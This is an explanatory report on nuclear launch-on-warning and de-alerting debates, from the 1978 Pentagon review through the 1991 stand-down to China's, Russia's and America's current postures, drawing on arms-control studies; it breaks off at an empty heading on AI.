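In 1978, the Pentagon reviewed launch under attack as part of a larger study of how to modernize its missiles. Murray (1978) sent the review to Secretary of Defense Harold Brown in *Interim Report on the PD-18 Study Modernization of the ICBM Force*. The reviewers thought that a credible option to launch under attack might help deterrence by creating "great uncertainty" in the minds of Soviet leaders, but they concluded that it was "not a viable alternative" to modernizing the force.

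They objected mainly to making the president decide within minutes, which he "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do". The separate targeting review similarly objected to forcing a "use or lose" choice on a president who had other ways to respond.

Supporters could answer that having the option to launch rapidly does not force a president to use it, but this is true only as long as the president can accept losing the ICBMs.

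### Odom's memorandum

William Odom argued against the new rapid-launch option on 8 October 1979, a week after it entered the war plan. On 3 October, a false report of a submarine-launched missile had brought him to the telephone at four in the morning. He told Brzezinski afterward that the White House could have connected the president at once, but that the president would have had only uncertain data, "on which no confident decision could have been made".

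In *Launch From Under Attack*, Odom (1979) recommended that Brzezinski ask Brown to withdraw the option. He did not think the warning system was good enough to establish that the ICBMs were under attack. He was more troubled by the "high probability" that an enemy would attack and disable the system. The option might have encouraged such an attack, because Soviet planners who expected the United States to launch on warning would have had an added reason to disable its warning system.

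The National Security Archive points out that a few weeks later, during the November alarm, satellites and other sensors helped officers confirm that no attack was under way. This partly answers Odom's first complaint, but seeing that no missiles are coming is easier than working out what a real attack is aimed at, and nobody was trying to blind the sensors that morning.

Odom also objected to the targets, which were empty Soviet silos and some conventional forces. He could not see what hitting them would achieve "beyond provoking a major Soviet response". Perez had instead suggested firing 200 to 300 Minutemen at important military targets away from cities, so that Soviet leaders would still have a reason to spare American cities. The Archive doubts that such an attack would have limited the war and notes that many Soviet military targets were close to population centers.

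His third objection was fratricide. If the president launched under attack and ordered one of the larger attacks in the war plan a few minutes later, the explosions from the first would destroy many of the warheads in the second. Planners could reduce this by combining the attacks and timing them together, but then the president would have to order a much bigger attack at the start.

Finally, Odom worried that news of the new option would leak. It would seem at odds with the government's professed aim of controlling escalation, and it would look like an admission that the United States had become strategically inferior. Kissinger and Scowcroft had wanted Moscow to suspect that such an option existed, but Odom thought the suspicion would do harm. His memorandum probably went no further than Brzezinski.

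### Keeping the option without relying on it

In 1975, in passages quoted by the National Security Archive, Builder and colleagues at RAND recommended developing the technical ability to launch under attack so that no enemy "would dare assume" the missiles would still be in their silos. But they advised against declaring this as a policy, because critics would oppose it as dangerous. They also thought that saving the ICBMs was not important enough to justify "such an awesome commitment".

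Their position depends on Soviet leaders learning enough about the capability to fear it, even though the American government says little about it. That is plausible, since Soviet intelligence could observe satellites, radars and fast missiles. But because it could not observe what a president would decide, the United States could have kept the equipment that worried Moscow while its president privately decided to wait.

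Reagan took much the same position in his 1981 directive, *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy*. He also ordered an increase in the Secure Reserve Force, a group of weapons that had to survive and remain usable after being held back for a long time. A larger reserve would make it easier to ignore a doubtful warning, because the president could still retaliate if the attack turned out to be real.

The MX made this position hard to maintain. Medalia had warned that the missile could not survive in silos without missile defenses, unless the United States launched it under attack. The Pentagon eventually put 50 of them in Minuteman silos anyway. The United States did not rely on launching early, because it had submarines, but its newest ICBMs would probably have survived a large, accurate attack only if a president had launched them in time. The targeting review had called launch under attack an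 interim measure, but according to the Arms Control Association it is still in effect.

### Could a practiced option stay unused?

No American president ordered a launch on warning during the Cold War. This is weak evidence that the option was safe, because no president is known to have faced a warning that his officers believed.

A rapid-launch option would not deter anyone who knew that crews could not carry it out, so the Air Force had to write checklists and practice. This did not make crews likely to fire on their own, since they still needed a valid order. But Blair (2020), in *Loose Cannons*, argued that the plans and procedures have a "momentum" of their own once set in motion, and that officers could "steamroll" a president into giving that order. He was writing about current American forces, but the procedures he described were much like those of the Cold War.

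Reagan's directive called for frequent exercises, with the president and the secretary of defense taking part twice a year. The exercises might make a president more cautious if he learned from them how often sensors were wrong and how many weapons would survive an attack. If every exercise simulated a real attack and he succeeded by launching in time, he would learn to see waiting as failure. It would be useful to know whether any exercise gave the president a false warning and rewarded him for not launching.

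Blair's fear is reasonable, but he is judging how people would behave in a situation that has never occurred. The strongest protection was probably a president's confidence that he could still retaliate later.

### Facts and judgments

Several of these disagreements were about facts. Tests could improve estimates of missile accuracy, better records could show how often warnings were false, and exercises could show whether a launch order would get out in time. David Packard left office as Deputy Secretary of Defense in 1972 so worried about the command system that he thought the United States "might not be able to respond at all to a surprise attack". The option's effect on Soviet leaders was also a factual question, but American officials had little evidence about it.

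York and the 1978 reviewers objected to the option on different grounds. York accepted that launch on warning could work, and the reviewers accepted that a president could decide in minutes. They thought the added deterrence did not justify the risk, or did not justify putting a president in that position.

A hypothetical example shows how that judgment depends on the facts. Suppose the chance of a Soviet attack on the silos is 1 in 1,000 a year and the option halves it, preventing one attack every 2,000 years on average. The option then prevents more wars than it starts if it causes a mistaken launch once every 10,000 years, but not if it causes one every 700 years. Suppose instead that American submarines have already reduced the chance of a Soviet attack to 1 in 100,000 a year. Halving that prevents only one attack every 200,000 years, so even one mistaken launch every 10,000 years would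 start far more wars than the option prevents.

The case for a rapid-launch option weakened as a Soviet attack seemed less likely. Kissinger doubted that the Soviet Union could carry out such an attack, which should have made him less interested in launching on warning, unless he mainly wanted the diplomatic benefits of seeming unpredictable.

The example also treats all nuclear wars as equally bad. A president might reasonably think he had a greater duty not to start one by mistake than to reduce the chance that someone else would start one. Such a president would reject the option at some accident rates that Brown might have accepted, even if they agreed on every number.

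## Would taking missiles off alert have made war less likely?

Taking missiles off alert would probably have made an accidental nuclear war less likely if each side had kept enough weapons the other could not find and destroy. Without such weapons, it might have made a crisis more dangerous, because each side would have had a reason to get its missiles ready first and then fire them.

De-alerting means making reversible changes to weapons or launch procedures so that launching takes longer. An ICBM's flight lasts less than an hour, so even an hour's delay would prevent a leader from launching on warning. By the time the missiles were ready, either warheads would have exploded or the warning would have proved false. Most proposals would add far more than an hour. Longer delays give better protection against unauthorized launches, but they leave a country unready for longer if a crisis turns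 into a war.

According to Ford, Fred Iklé urged the two superpowers in 1973 to replace their "doomsday catapults" with weapons that nobody could launch quickly. Most of the detailed proposals came after the Cold War, when the missiles were still on alert but the two governments were no longer enemies.

### Ways to delay a launch

A maintenance crew can take a Minuteman missile off alert by entering its silo and flipping a safety switch that blocks outside launch signals. Blair, in *De-alerting Strategic Forces*, thought the United States could do this immediately. In an earlier paper, *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* (1997), he and the Princeton arms-control researchers Feiveson and von Hippel proposed pinning open the switches that let the rocket engines ignite. Either way, crews would have to visit every silo again before the force could fire.

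Russian specialists were also considering removing the battery that powers a missile's guidance system in flight, or replacing its nose cone with a flat cover that would shelter the warheads but keep the missile from flying. Another option was to remove the device that makes high-pressure gas to raise the silo lid, so that a large crane would have to lift it. The 1997 article *From Nuclear Deterrence to Mutual Safety* suggested putting heavy objects on the lids and removing the explosive charges that blow them open. A satellite could probably see a weighted lid or a crane, but not a missing battery.

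Russia's truck-mounted missiles could launch from inside their garages through sliding roofs. Blair and his co-authors suggested altering the roofs or disabling the launchers.

Submarines are easy to take off alert, but it is hard to verify that this has been done. In 1997 about half of the American missile submarines at sea were on "modified alert" as they traveled to their launch stations. Their crews had to remove flood plates from the launch tubes and complete other steps before they could fire. Blair and colleagues wanted most boats to stay in that condition. American crews could also remove the missiles' guidance systems and store them on board, but Russian crews could not reach their missiles from inside the boat. Blair later proposed sending American submarines on patrol without "inverters", electronic devices that technicians fit to the launch tubes.

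A navy could also keep its submarines out of range of their targets. At 20 knots a submarine covers 480 nautical miles in a day, so a boat that far beyond its missiles' range would need a day to get close enough to fire. But to prove that a submarine was out of range, the navy would have to reveal roughly where it was, and submarines rely on staying hidden to survive.

The most thorough method is to store warheads apart from their missiles. Blair suggested keeping the warheads nearby at first. Of 450 Minuteman silos, 225 would hold missiles without warheads, and the silos next to them would hold the warheads. Eleven submarines would each carry 11 unarmed missiles, with the warheads in other tubes. With bomber weapons included, this would leave the United States with about 500 warheads, in too many places for an attacker to destroy them all easily.

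Putting all the warheads in a few central depots would delay a launch the longest, but Blair warned that a country with even a few hidden weapons could then destroy most of its opponent's arsenal. Before anyone did this, he wanted an exact count of every warhead, the participation of at least the five recognized nuclear powers, strict rules for returning weapons to alert, and depots that could withstand a small nuclear attack.

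Blair estimated the delays in the table, some alone and some with colleagues. Some of the ways of checking are inferred from where the equipment is.

| Method | Time needed to reverse it | How the other side could check |
|---|---|---|
| Removing prompt-launch plans and target data | Many hours for targets, many days for procedures | Hardly at all |
| Safety switches in silos | About 24 hours for most missiles | Visits to the silos |
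| Disabled mobile launchers | At least some hours | Visits to the garages |
| Submarines on modified alert | About 18 hours | Hardly at all while they are at sea |
| Submarines without inverters | About 24 hours | Visits before they leave port |
| Warheads in neighboring silos or tubes | Days to weeks | Joint monitoring of warheads and launchers |
| Warheads in central depots | Weeks to months | Satellites, inspections and a full count of warheads |

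### The stand-down of 1991

Both governments took weapons off alert in 1991 without negotiating a treaty first. On 27 September, about a month after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush ordered all American strategic bombers to stand down from alert. Crews soon unloaded the bombers' nuclear weapons and put them in storage. Bush also took 450 Minuteman II ICBMs and the missiles on ten Poseidon submarines off alert. These steps took only a few days.

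President Gorbachev responded a week later. He ordered the deactivation of more than 500 land-based missiles and six submarines, promised to keep his bombers at low readiness, and confined his rail-mobile missiles to their bases.

Ford, a former senior American arms-control official, considers this a poor precedent because it is easy to "de-alert what one does not wish to keep at all". The Minuteman IIs and Poseidons were already due for elimination under a new arms treaty. *De-Alerting of U.S. Nuclear Forces* (Bailey and Barish, 1998), a critique from the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, classed the Minuteman II stand-down as "deactivation" because nobody planned to return those missiles to service.

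But the United States kept its bombers and would have had to reload them in a crisis. Kristensen and McKinzie (2012) point out in *Reducing Alert Rates of Nuclear Weapons*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), that other weapons also stayed in service at lower readiness. In 1995 NATO lengthened the time needed to ready its nuclear fighter-bombers from minutes to weeks, and in 2002 to months. In 1998 Britain announced that its submarine on patrol would normally need days' notice to fire.

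Officials had worried about reversing such steps. Two years before the stand-down, General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, warned that loading nuclear weapons onto ships during rising tensions could send "an unintended and possibly exaggerated signal". In 1991 he had the ships' weapons unloaded anyway. Kristensen and McKinzie found that none of these measures had proved destabilizing by 2012. That is encouraging, but the United States and Russia had hundreds of missiles ready to fire throughout those years, so the experience is weak evidence about a crisis in which neither side has any missiles ready.

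### Two half-measures

In January 1994 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming their missiles at each other's countries, and the pledge took effect that May. American missiles were then aimed at the open ocean, so one launched by accident should fall into the sea.

The pledge did almost nothing to reduce the risk of launching on a false warning. A president who believed an attack was coming would order strikes on real targets, and crews could load those targets back into the missiles within seconds (Blair and colleagues) or minutes (Kristensen and McKinzie). U.S. Strategic Command, which had taken over the nuclear forces from Strategic Air Command, accepted the change as an "easy-to-reverse action" with "no deterrent or war fighting impact".

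Detargeting may not have protected the United States from an accidental Russian launch. Blair and colleagues wrote that a Russian missile with no target loaded would automatically return to its main wartime target. But a Russian specialist cited in the EastWest Institute's *Reframing Nuclear De-Alert* (2009) said that Russian missiles set to "zero" could not be launched at all, even at their assigned targets. The two accounts may describe different missiles or settings. The US government could not easily check, because it cannot see what is stored in a Russian missile's guidance computer.

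The two governments also signed agreements in 1998 and 2000 to set up a joint center where they would share data from their warning systems and notify each other of missile launches. Such a center might have helped in a case like the Norwegian research rocket of 1995. It never opened, which the EastWest Institute blames on several difficulties, including secrecy. In 2009 a commission on American nuclear policy recommended reviving the plan.

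Shared data would have been most useful in calm times, because in a crisis, Russian officers who suspected an American attack would have had to trust American officers' word that none was under way.

### Russia's weak sensors and exposed missiles

Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel published their proposal when Russia was short of money, and their case depended heavily on how this had weakened its forces. They wrote that only a third of Russia's modern warning radars were working and that at least two of the nine positions for its warning satellites were empty. These gaps mattered because officers with poor sensors need more time to check an alarm.

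Yet Russian leaders had reason to think they had less time, because so many of their missiles were exposed. Russia usually had only two of its 26 missile submarines on patrol. It kept one or two regiments of truck-mounted missiles in the field and about 40 regiments in garages. According to Blair and colleagues, the General Staff apparently feared that only tens of missiles could retaliate after an American attack. Russia had therefore prepared some of the submarines in port and the missiles in garages to launch on warning, along with those in silos. It had less than 15 minutes to detect an attack, decide how to respond and send the orders.

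Taking missiles off alert would have let Russian officers wait to find out whether an alarm was real. If the Americans had done it, a surprise attack on Russia would also have been harder to carry out, and the General Staff would have had less reason to hurry.

The three researchers also worried about launches that no president had ordered. Utilities had cut the power to Russian nuclear sites over unpaid bills, and critical electronic equipment sometimes switched to combat mode for no apparent reason. A CIA report warned that some submarine crews might be able to fire without codes from the General Staff. During the coup of August 1991, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff had controlled the nuclear weapons for three days. If the missiles had lacked warheads or guidance parts, anyone who seized control of them would have needed many more people and much more time to launch.

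Bailey and Barish thought these fears were exaggerated. In early 1997 the Russian defense minister, Igor Rodionov, said that his country's missiles might become "uncontrollable", but other officials contradicted him, and in March he called the nuclear forces "reliable and stable". General Eugene Habiger, the head of U.S. Strategic Command, visited Russia in 1997 and 1998, saw nuclear storage sites, and judged their security "excellent". His visits are good evidence of physical security at the sites, but much weaker evidence of whether the radars worked or what a Russian president would do if they were wrong.

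Bailey and Barish also cited Vladimir Dvorkin, who told American specialists in August 1997 that Russia relied mainly on the survival of its mobile missiles, not on launch on warning. His claim is hard to reconcile with how few of those missiles left their garages, and with his 2015 statement that Russia had never said it would rely mostly on retaliation.

### The race to re-alert

Opponents of de-alerting worry about a re-alerting race, in which each government hurries to make its missiles ready because it fears that the other will finish first. The side that finished first would briefly be able to destroy the other's missiles before they could be launched. Ford compares this to 1914, when Germany's war plan required major victories before Russia finished mobilizing, so mobilization by one country pushed the other toward war.

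The Obama administration accepted this argument. As a candidate, Barack Obama had promised to work with Russia to take nuclear weapons off "hair-trigger alert". But his administration's 2010 Nuclear Posture Review rejected lowering the alert rate of ICBMs or keeping fewer submarines at sea. It found that such steps could give an adversary "the incentive to attack before 're-alerting' was complete". It also called for giving the president as much time as possible to decide.

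These two positions concern different decisions. Advocates of de-alerting want to lengthen the minutes between a warning and the expected impact, while skeptics want to lengthen the days or weeks of a crisis before a president feels he has to prepare for war. Keith Payne, a former Pentagon official, told Congress in 2012 that the ICBM gives a president the most time "because it is prompt", meaning that a president whose missiles are always ready can put off any provocative step. A group that included General Cartwright argued in the same year that keeping missiles ready to launch on short notice severely limits a president's ability to deliberate. Both claims can be true, so the choice depends partly on whether war is more likely to start from a false warning or an escalating crisis.

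Kristensen and McKinzie reply that the race to re-alert already exists. In a crisis the United States would send more submarines to sea, load its bombers and perhaps add warheads to its missiles, while Russia would disperse its mobile launchers. Each side would see the other's preparations. Obama's review, which raised concerns about re-alerting, still kept a reserve of warheads for loading in a crisis. The two analysts conclude that if re-alerting would be destabilizing after de-alerting, it is "just as destabilizing" today.

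That goes too far, because today a government that falls behind in preparing its forces still has hundreds of warheads ready to fire, so its opponent would gain little by striking quickly. If neither side had anything ready, being first could matter much more. They also reply, more convincingly, that a race that takes three months gives diplomats more chances to stop it than one that takes three hours. But this helps only if neither side can ready a dangerous number of weapons early in the race.

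According to Bailey and Barish, Senator Bob Smith expected the United States to hesitate to re-alert its missiles because doing so would look provocative, so he regarded de-alerting as permanent disarmament. This is the opposite of the fear of a race to re-alert. The same government could not both hesitate and race, but one side could hesitate while the other hurried.

### Red and blue

Kristensen and McKinzie tested the race to re-alert with an imaginary conflict between two countries, red and blue. Each has ten ICBMs in silos, all off alert, with ten warheads on each missile. In a crisis, both hurry to get their missiles ready. Blue finishes first and fires two missiles, aiming two warheads at each red silo. Each silo has a 5 percent chance of surviving, so red has probably lost all its missiles, while blue still has eight missiles with 80 warheads.

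The chance that all ten red missiles are destroyed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. That leaves about a 40 percent chance that at least one survives, and a single missile could destroy ten blue cities. The analysts deliberately chose forces that favor a first strike, but they still conclude that blue would not accept this risk.

The result depends on how well the silos resist attack. If each had a 1 percent chance of surviving, the chance that red could retaliate would fall to about 10 percent. At 20 percent per silo, it would rise to 89 percent.

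It also depends on whether red can use a missile that survives. The example assumes that it can, but red's missiles were off alert when blue attacked, so crews would have to finish preparing any surviving missile amid the damage. Blue could use that time to fire again. A second attack like the first would cut each silo's overall chance of survival to 0.25 percent and red's chance of retaliating to about 2.5 percent, and blue would still have 60 warheads. Bailey and Barish had made the general objection that an enemy could destroy weapons that survived a first strike but were not ready to fire.

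Blue's choice also depends on what it expects if it waits. A 40 percent chance of losing ten cities is terrible compared with peace, but in a race blue may fear that red is about to attack. If blue strikes once, about five red warheads will survive on average. If it waits and red strikes first, red will have 80 left to use against blue's cities. By this crude count of the warheads that might hit blue, striking first looks better if blue thinks the chance of a red attack is above one in 16. The red-and-blue example leaves out this reciprocal fear, which Schelling described.

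Different weapons would remove most of the temptation to strike first. Suppose each country had 100 missiles with one warhead each, so that blue could fire only one warhead at each silo. If a silo has a 5 percent chance of surviving two independent shots, it has about a 22 percent chance of surviving one. Blue could fire everything and still leave red with about 22 missiles. Or suppose red kept its ten silos but also had a hidden submarine with ten warheads that it could fire after an attack. Blue would then face near-certain retaliation however quickly it re-alerted, and red would have less reason to race to re-alert.

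Kristensen and McKinzie also estimated how many warheads in silos would survive a surprise attack by the other side if the United States and Russia took all their real strategic forces off alert. They put the number at about 88 American or 37 Russian warheads. They calculated that 37 Russian warheads could cause more than 115 million casualties in American cities. The prospect of such losses would deter almost anyone who was calm, but the estimate again depends on Russia still being able to prepare and fire the missiles.

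### Cheating and inspection

If both sides were supposed to have all their weapons off alert, a country that secretly kept a few ready could gain a great deal. Ford thinks the worst case might be if both cheated and each believed it was the only one. One side might then attack, expecting no immediate retaliation, and be struck back at once.

The reward for cheating depends on how many targets the cheater would have to hit. A dozen hidden warheads could destroy a dozen depots but would do little to 450 silos or to submarines at sea. Kristensen and McKinzie doubt that a country could secretly ready enough weapons for a disarming attack, and they are probably right as long as the other side's weapons stay dispersed.

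Inspection is of limited help. In April 1999 Ted Warner, an assistant secretary of defense, told Congress that many de-alerting measures could not be verified, and that those that could be, such as removing warheads, would be "highly destabilizing in a crisis" because steps to reverse them could set off a chain of events. Ford argues that good inspection would let each side see quickly that the other was re-alerting, which might start the race to re-alert sooner. Without good inspection, neither side would trust the other to stay off alert.

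Agreed rules for re-alerting might ease this a little. If both sides had to announce that they were re-alerting and do it slowly, an inspector who saw one warhead being moved would know whether the move broke the rules. But a frightened government might break the rules or send the inspectors away.

Karas (2001), in *De-alerting and De-activating Strategic Nuclear Weapons*, a Sandia National Laboratories study, set out criteria for a stable arrangement. According to Kristensen and McKinzie, he found no de-alerting measure that met them, but thought some would suit weapons already due for elimination. Removing those weapons would also reduce the need to keep others on alert. Taking them off alert would have repeated the part of the 1991 stand-down that Ford considered easy, but it would still have left fewer missiles ready to launch on a false warning.

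The public cannot fully judge the official studies. Kristensen and McKinzie found that almost none of the studies they could read analyzed how a crisis would unfold, and that the ones that apparently did were secret.

### Keeping some weapons safe

Bailey and Barish argued that de-alerting would make a first strike more attractive, because an aggressor could destroy weapons before their owner made them ready. They made this argument about weapons that are "not survivable", which is an important limit. Kristensen and McKinzie note that the argument also appears to assume that only the United States would de-alert.

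The United States could have met the objection by leaving its submarines at sea. A Defense Department report of May 2012 concluded that, mainly because of those submarines, the United States could still retaliate against a significant number of important targets even after a Russian disarming strike. If so, it could have put safety switches on its ICBMs without losing its ability to retaliate. Kristensen and McKinzie add that the submarines would not need to be on alert either, if enough of them were at sea and secure. An attacker would have to find a submarine to exploit the 18 hours its crew would need to put it back on alert.

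Crews that need a day to prepare their missiles need hiding places, but they also need communications that can deliver an order after a day of nuclear war. Ford therefore wanted to strengthen the command system first. He argued that if leaders were confident they could still direct a retaliation after an attack, they would have less reason to launch on warning, even with their missiles on alert. He also favored missile defenses, which are a more doubtful remedy because Russian planners might fear that the United States could strike first and use its defenses to stop the few missiles that survived.

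In 1998 the British government kept its patrolling submarine at several days' notice to fire but refused to store the warheads ashore. It argued that removing them would create "a new vulnerability" and might force a government into hasty decisions. Because Britain depended on one submarine at a time, it could safely delay a launch but could not safely remove the warheads.

### Giving up launch on warning without de-alerting

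A government can also keep its missiles ready but decide not to fire them until a nuclear weapon has exploded. A false warning could then not lead to a launch, and because the missiles would already be on alert, there would be no race to re-alert them in a crisis. If Podvig is right about Soviet procedures, Moscow followed a similar policy for part of the Cold War.

Science for Peace argues that a policy of not launching on warning needs no verification. That is right as far as false warnings are concerned. If the United States gives up launch on warning, an American false alarm immediately becomes less dangerous, whether or not Russia believes the promise. Russia benefits too, because it is the country that American missiles launched by mistake would have hit. Either country can therefore adopt the policy without waiting for the other.

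A policy of not launching on warning would not do everything that physical de-alerting does. Someone who gained unauthorized control of the missiles could still launch them. The policy would also do little to reassure an opponent who feared a first strike, because the opponent could not see it. And a frightened president could change his mind in seconds, which is why Blair wanted to make a quick launch physically impossible.

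A government could make a decision to give up launch on warning harder to reverse by removing the option from its war plan, rewriting the checklists and ending the drills. Blair estimated that restoring such procedures would take many days. Officers could no longer hand the president a prepared plan for launching before impact, although he could still order one of the other attacks. This would have cost little and left enough missiles ready to satisfy most people who feared a re-alerting race, but not those who thought the risk of hitting empty silos helped deter an attacker.

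Russian and American specialists who met in Switzerland in 2009 reached a similar view, according to the EastWest Institute. They saw no fundamental obstacle to lowering readiness if governments treated it as a shift toward retaliating after an attack and didn't argue only about switches and warheads. But some of the Russians said that launch on warning was especially important to their country, which kept most of its warheads on ICBMs in silos.

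### Which country could wait?

The objections to de-alerting are weakest for the American ICBMs. By 2012 nearly all of these carried a single warhead, so an attacker would have to use at least one warhead to destroy each missile. American submarines could also retaliate if every silo were lost. The United States could have taken these missiles off alert on its own.

The objections to taking missiles off alert are much stronger for Russia than for the United States. Kristensen and McKinzie estimated in 2012 that more than 85 percent of Russia's alert warheads were on ICBMs, mostly on two types of missile that each carried several warheads. If Russia had de-alerted those missiles while leaving its submarines in port and its mobile launchers in garages, a few accurate American warheads could have destroyed a large part of its arsenal. Russia would first have needed to move more of its weapons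 to where the United States could not find them. It would have needed to do this in calm times, because moving them during a crisis might look like preparation for an attack.

This makes a strictly equal exchange less sensible than it sounds. As a first step, Kristensen and McKinzie proposed taking two-thirds of the US Minuteman missiles and all of Russia's SS-19s off alert. The United States would still have had about 660 warheads ready and Russia about 700. That was enough that neither would have had much to fear from a race to put missiles back on alert, but either could still have launched hundreds of warheads because of a false warning. To remove that danger, both governments would also have had to give up launching the remaining missiles on warning.

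The United States and Russia each still had about 900 nuclear weapons ready to launch within minutes in 2017, according to Wright (2017), in *We've Said It, the Post Says It, Now SciAm Too*.

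## Are the same fears moving states toward rapid launch today?

Fear of a disarming first strike is probably the main reason China has been building the means to launch on warning. It explains less about Russia and the United States, which could already launch quickly decades ago and kept that ability through years when a surprise attack seemed very unlikely.

### What China has built

For decades China could not have launched on warning, because it stored its warheads apart from its missiles and had no early-warning satellites. It had also promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. Its leaders thought they could deter an attack as long as a few of their warheads could reach the enemy in retaliation.

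China's arsenal has since grown quickly. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (Cheng, 2025) reports that the Pentagon estimated it at 200 warheads in 2020 and 600 in 2024, and expected 1,000 by 2030. In 2021, analysts found three fields with hundreds of new missile silos.

Chinese military writers call launch on warning "early warning counterstrike". In 2019 the Pentagon's annual report on China's military treated this as an aspiration. The December 2025 edition, quoted by the Arms Control Association, says China is making "progress on its attempts to achieve" it.

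Logan and Saunders (2025), in *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture*, a study for the Defense Department, concluded that China had what it needed for a rudimentary launch-on-warning posture: sensors, missiles ready to fire at short notice, and a command system that could decide in time. But they did not think the Chinese military had adopted the posture yet. Cheng thinks it is "likely adopting" one.

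Defence24's *Launch on warning: How China is rewriting its nuclear doctrine* takes its details from the same study. China has at least three infrared warning satellites, so few that losing one could blind the system. It also has at least seven large radars, with a reported range of about 4,000 kilometers. An ICBM that flies 10,000 kilometers in 30 minutes covers the last 4,000 kilometers in about 12 minutes, so Chinese leaders would need the satellites for more warning than that.

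China's Rocket Force, which operates the country's land-based missiles, now keeps part of its arsenal on continuous alert. In one reported exercise, a brigade fired its missile and dispersed its equipment a minute before the simulated warheads were due to arrive.

China's command system may be the slowest part of a launch. A launch order reportedly has to come from both the Central Military Commission and the Politburo Standing Committee, and nobody could realistically assemble both within half an hour. To launch that quickly, China would have to either let fewer people decide or choose its response in advance. Defence24 warns that a prepared response might then begin with too little time to reach Xi Jinping, the only person who could stop it.

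This equipment does not prove that China intends to fire before impact, because the radars also support missile defense and fast missiles would be just as useful for launch from under attack.

### Fear, status or imitation?

In a white paper of November 2025, the Chinese government accuses the United States of strengthening its "war-fighting capabilities" and deliberately blurring the line between missile defense and offense. The paper says China is improving its early warning and "rapid response", but does not confirm the Pentagon's claim about early warning counterstrike.

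Chinese military textbooks are more explicit but less authoritative. In the 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, scholars at China's Academy of Military Science wrote that China could strike back once it was certain that nuclear missiles were on their way. They assumed this was consistent with China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first, because the enemy would already have attacked. But Fu Cong, then the foreign ministry's top arms control official, said in 2019 that launching on warning would break the promise. If the warning were false, he would plainly be right, since China would have fired first.

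China has good reason to fear losing its ICBMs to an American first strike. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes a model in which no more than two or three survive such a strike, even if China fills all its new silos with armed missiles. Missile defenses could then stop those few. If interceptors had an 80 percent chance of stopping each of three missiles, for example, the chance of stopping all three would be about 51 percent. Launching a hundred missiles on warning would overwhelm a limited defense.

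The results of models like this depend on their assumptions, and Chinese planners may use different ones. But the order of events also suggests that fear was a motive. According to Defence24, the missile force ordered more research on early warning counterstrike in 2010, several years before the arsenal began growing rapidly. At that time, a single attack might have destroyed most of the arsenal. *Launch-On-Warning and China's Nuclear Posture*, an Indian paper from 2020, also named American precision weapons, surveillance and missile defense as the reasons China might change its posture.

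The desire for status explains the size of China's build-up better than it explains the preparations to respond quickly. Cheng reports that some analysts connect the larger arsenal to Xi's ambitions for China as a world power, while others think Beijing wants more freedom to act in a war over Taiwan. A government could gain prestige from silos and parades without training crews to fire a minute before impact.

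Imitation is harder to rule out as a motive. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) reports that a 2020 Chinese military textbook treats rapid response and high alert as prerequisites for the later development of a nuclear force. That could reflect a belief that mature nuclear powers have both as a matter of course.

If fear is the main reason China is moving toward rapid launch, it should rely on rapid launch less as its mobile missiles and submarines become harder to find. If it keeps cutting reaction times, imitation or the Rocket Force's own interests will look like more important causes. Cheng warns that even Chinese officials may not know Xi's reasons.

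### Would China check a warning twice?

China has both satellites and radars, so it could require both to report an attack. Richter and Tom think it probably doesn't. They cite a 2018 review of 904 Chinese technical papers on AI, in which Chinese researchers worried mainly about missing a real attack, while American military analysts worried more about false alarms. They also mention a Rocket Force research director who won praise for removing security measures that slowed command.

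Their other concern is sensor fusion, in which software combines data from several sensors into one result. Suppose a program scores each sensor's evidence out of 100 and raises the alarm when the total reaches 100. Sunlight might cause a false satellite reading that scores 95, while a radar that detects almost nothing scores 5. The program would raise a false alarm, which would not happen if each sensor had to confirm the attack separately. Fusion can still reduce random errors, and officers could keep the separate readings on another screen. But with a few minutes left, they might look only at the combined result.

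This is weak evidence about China's actual launch rules, because Richter and Tom rely on open publications and governments keep such rules secret. The US government, for example, did not know about the Soviet preliminary command. Some Chinese officers are aware of the risk of false alarms. In 2021 a writer in the military's newspaper cited those of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automatic retaliation.

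### Russia's "reliable data"

Russia's public nuclear doctrine allows for launch on warning. The 2020 version reserved the right to use nuclear weapons on "receipt of reliable data on the launch of ballistic missiles" attacking Russia or its allies. In 2024 the government extended this to reliable data on a "massive launch (take-off) of air and space attack means".

Many aircraft and cruise missiles can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, so even accurate sensors could detect a real attack without showing whether it was nuclear.

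Podvig accepts that the wording allows a launch based on warning data alone but cautions against reading it as an operating plan. The government may have published it to keep an attacker uncertain, much as Reagan wanted to do with Soviet planners. He thinks the basic procedure is probably still the Soviet one, because the reasons for it have not changed.

That last step is open to question. He argued that the Soviets chose as they did partly because American missiles in the 1970s were too inaccurate for a disarming strike, and this is no longer true. Geography still limits how early Russian radars can detect an attack, which makes launch on warning risky for Russia but also gives its leaders more reason to fear waiting. Russia claims the option in its doctrine, but we can't tell from that what the General Staff would advise with ten minutes left.

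### An American option that outlived the fear

In 2013 guidance, President Obama told the Pentagon to look for ways to reduce the role of launch under attack, since a surprise disarming strike had become very unlikely, but he kept the capability. The first Trump administration rejected taking ICBMs off alert in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review. The Biden administration kept the launch option in its 2022 review but said that the United States did not rely on it.

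Fear of a disarming strike therefore better explains why the United States adopted the option of rapid launch than why it still has it. The option now takes little to maintain, and officials still value the uncertainty it creates.

The fear could return. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads until it expired in February 2026. Either country can now load more warheads onto its existing missiles, which would increase the threat to the other's silos. The United States also has to plan for a much larger Chinese force.

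In August 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, described a review of the guidance on using nuclear weapons. According to a Washington Times report relayed by the Greek outlet Newsbomb, the review is meant to give the president more options for using tactical nuclear weapons in a regional war. Colby said it was not a full review of nuclear strategy. The details are classified, but stated US policy on when the country might use nuclear weapons has not changed.

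Commentators have been less restrained, as in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026). The reported aims concern which weapons a president could use in a regional war, not whether to rely on launch under attack. They might still affect Chinese and Russian fears, because a limited nuclear strike near either country's borders could destroy radars or command posts it would need in a larger war.

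### Minutes saved by AI

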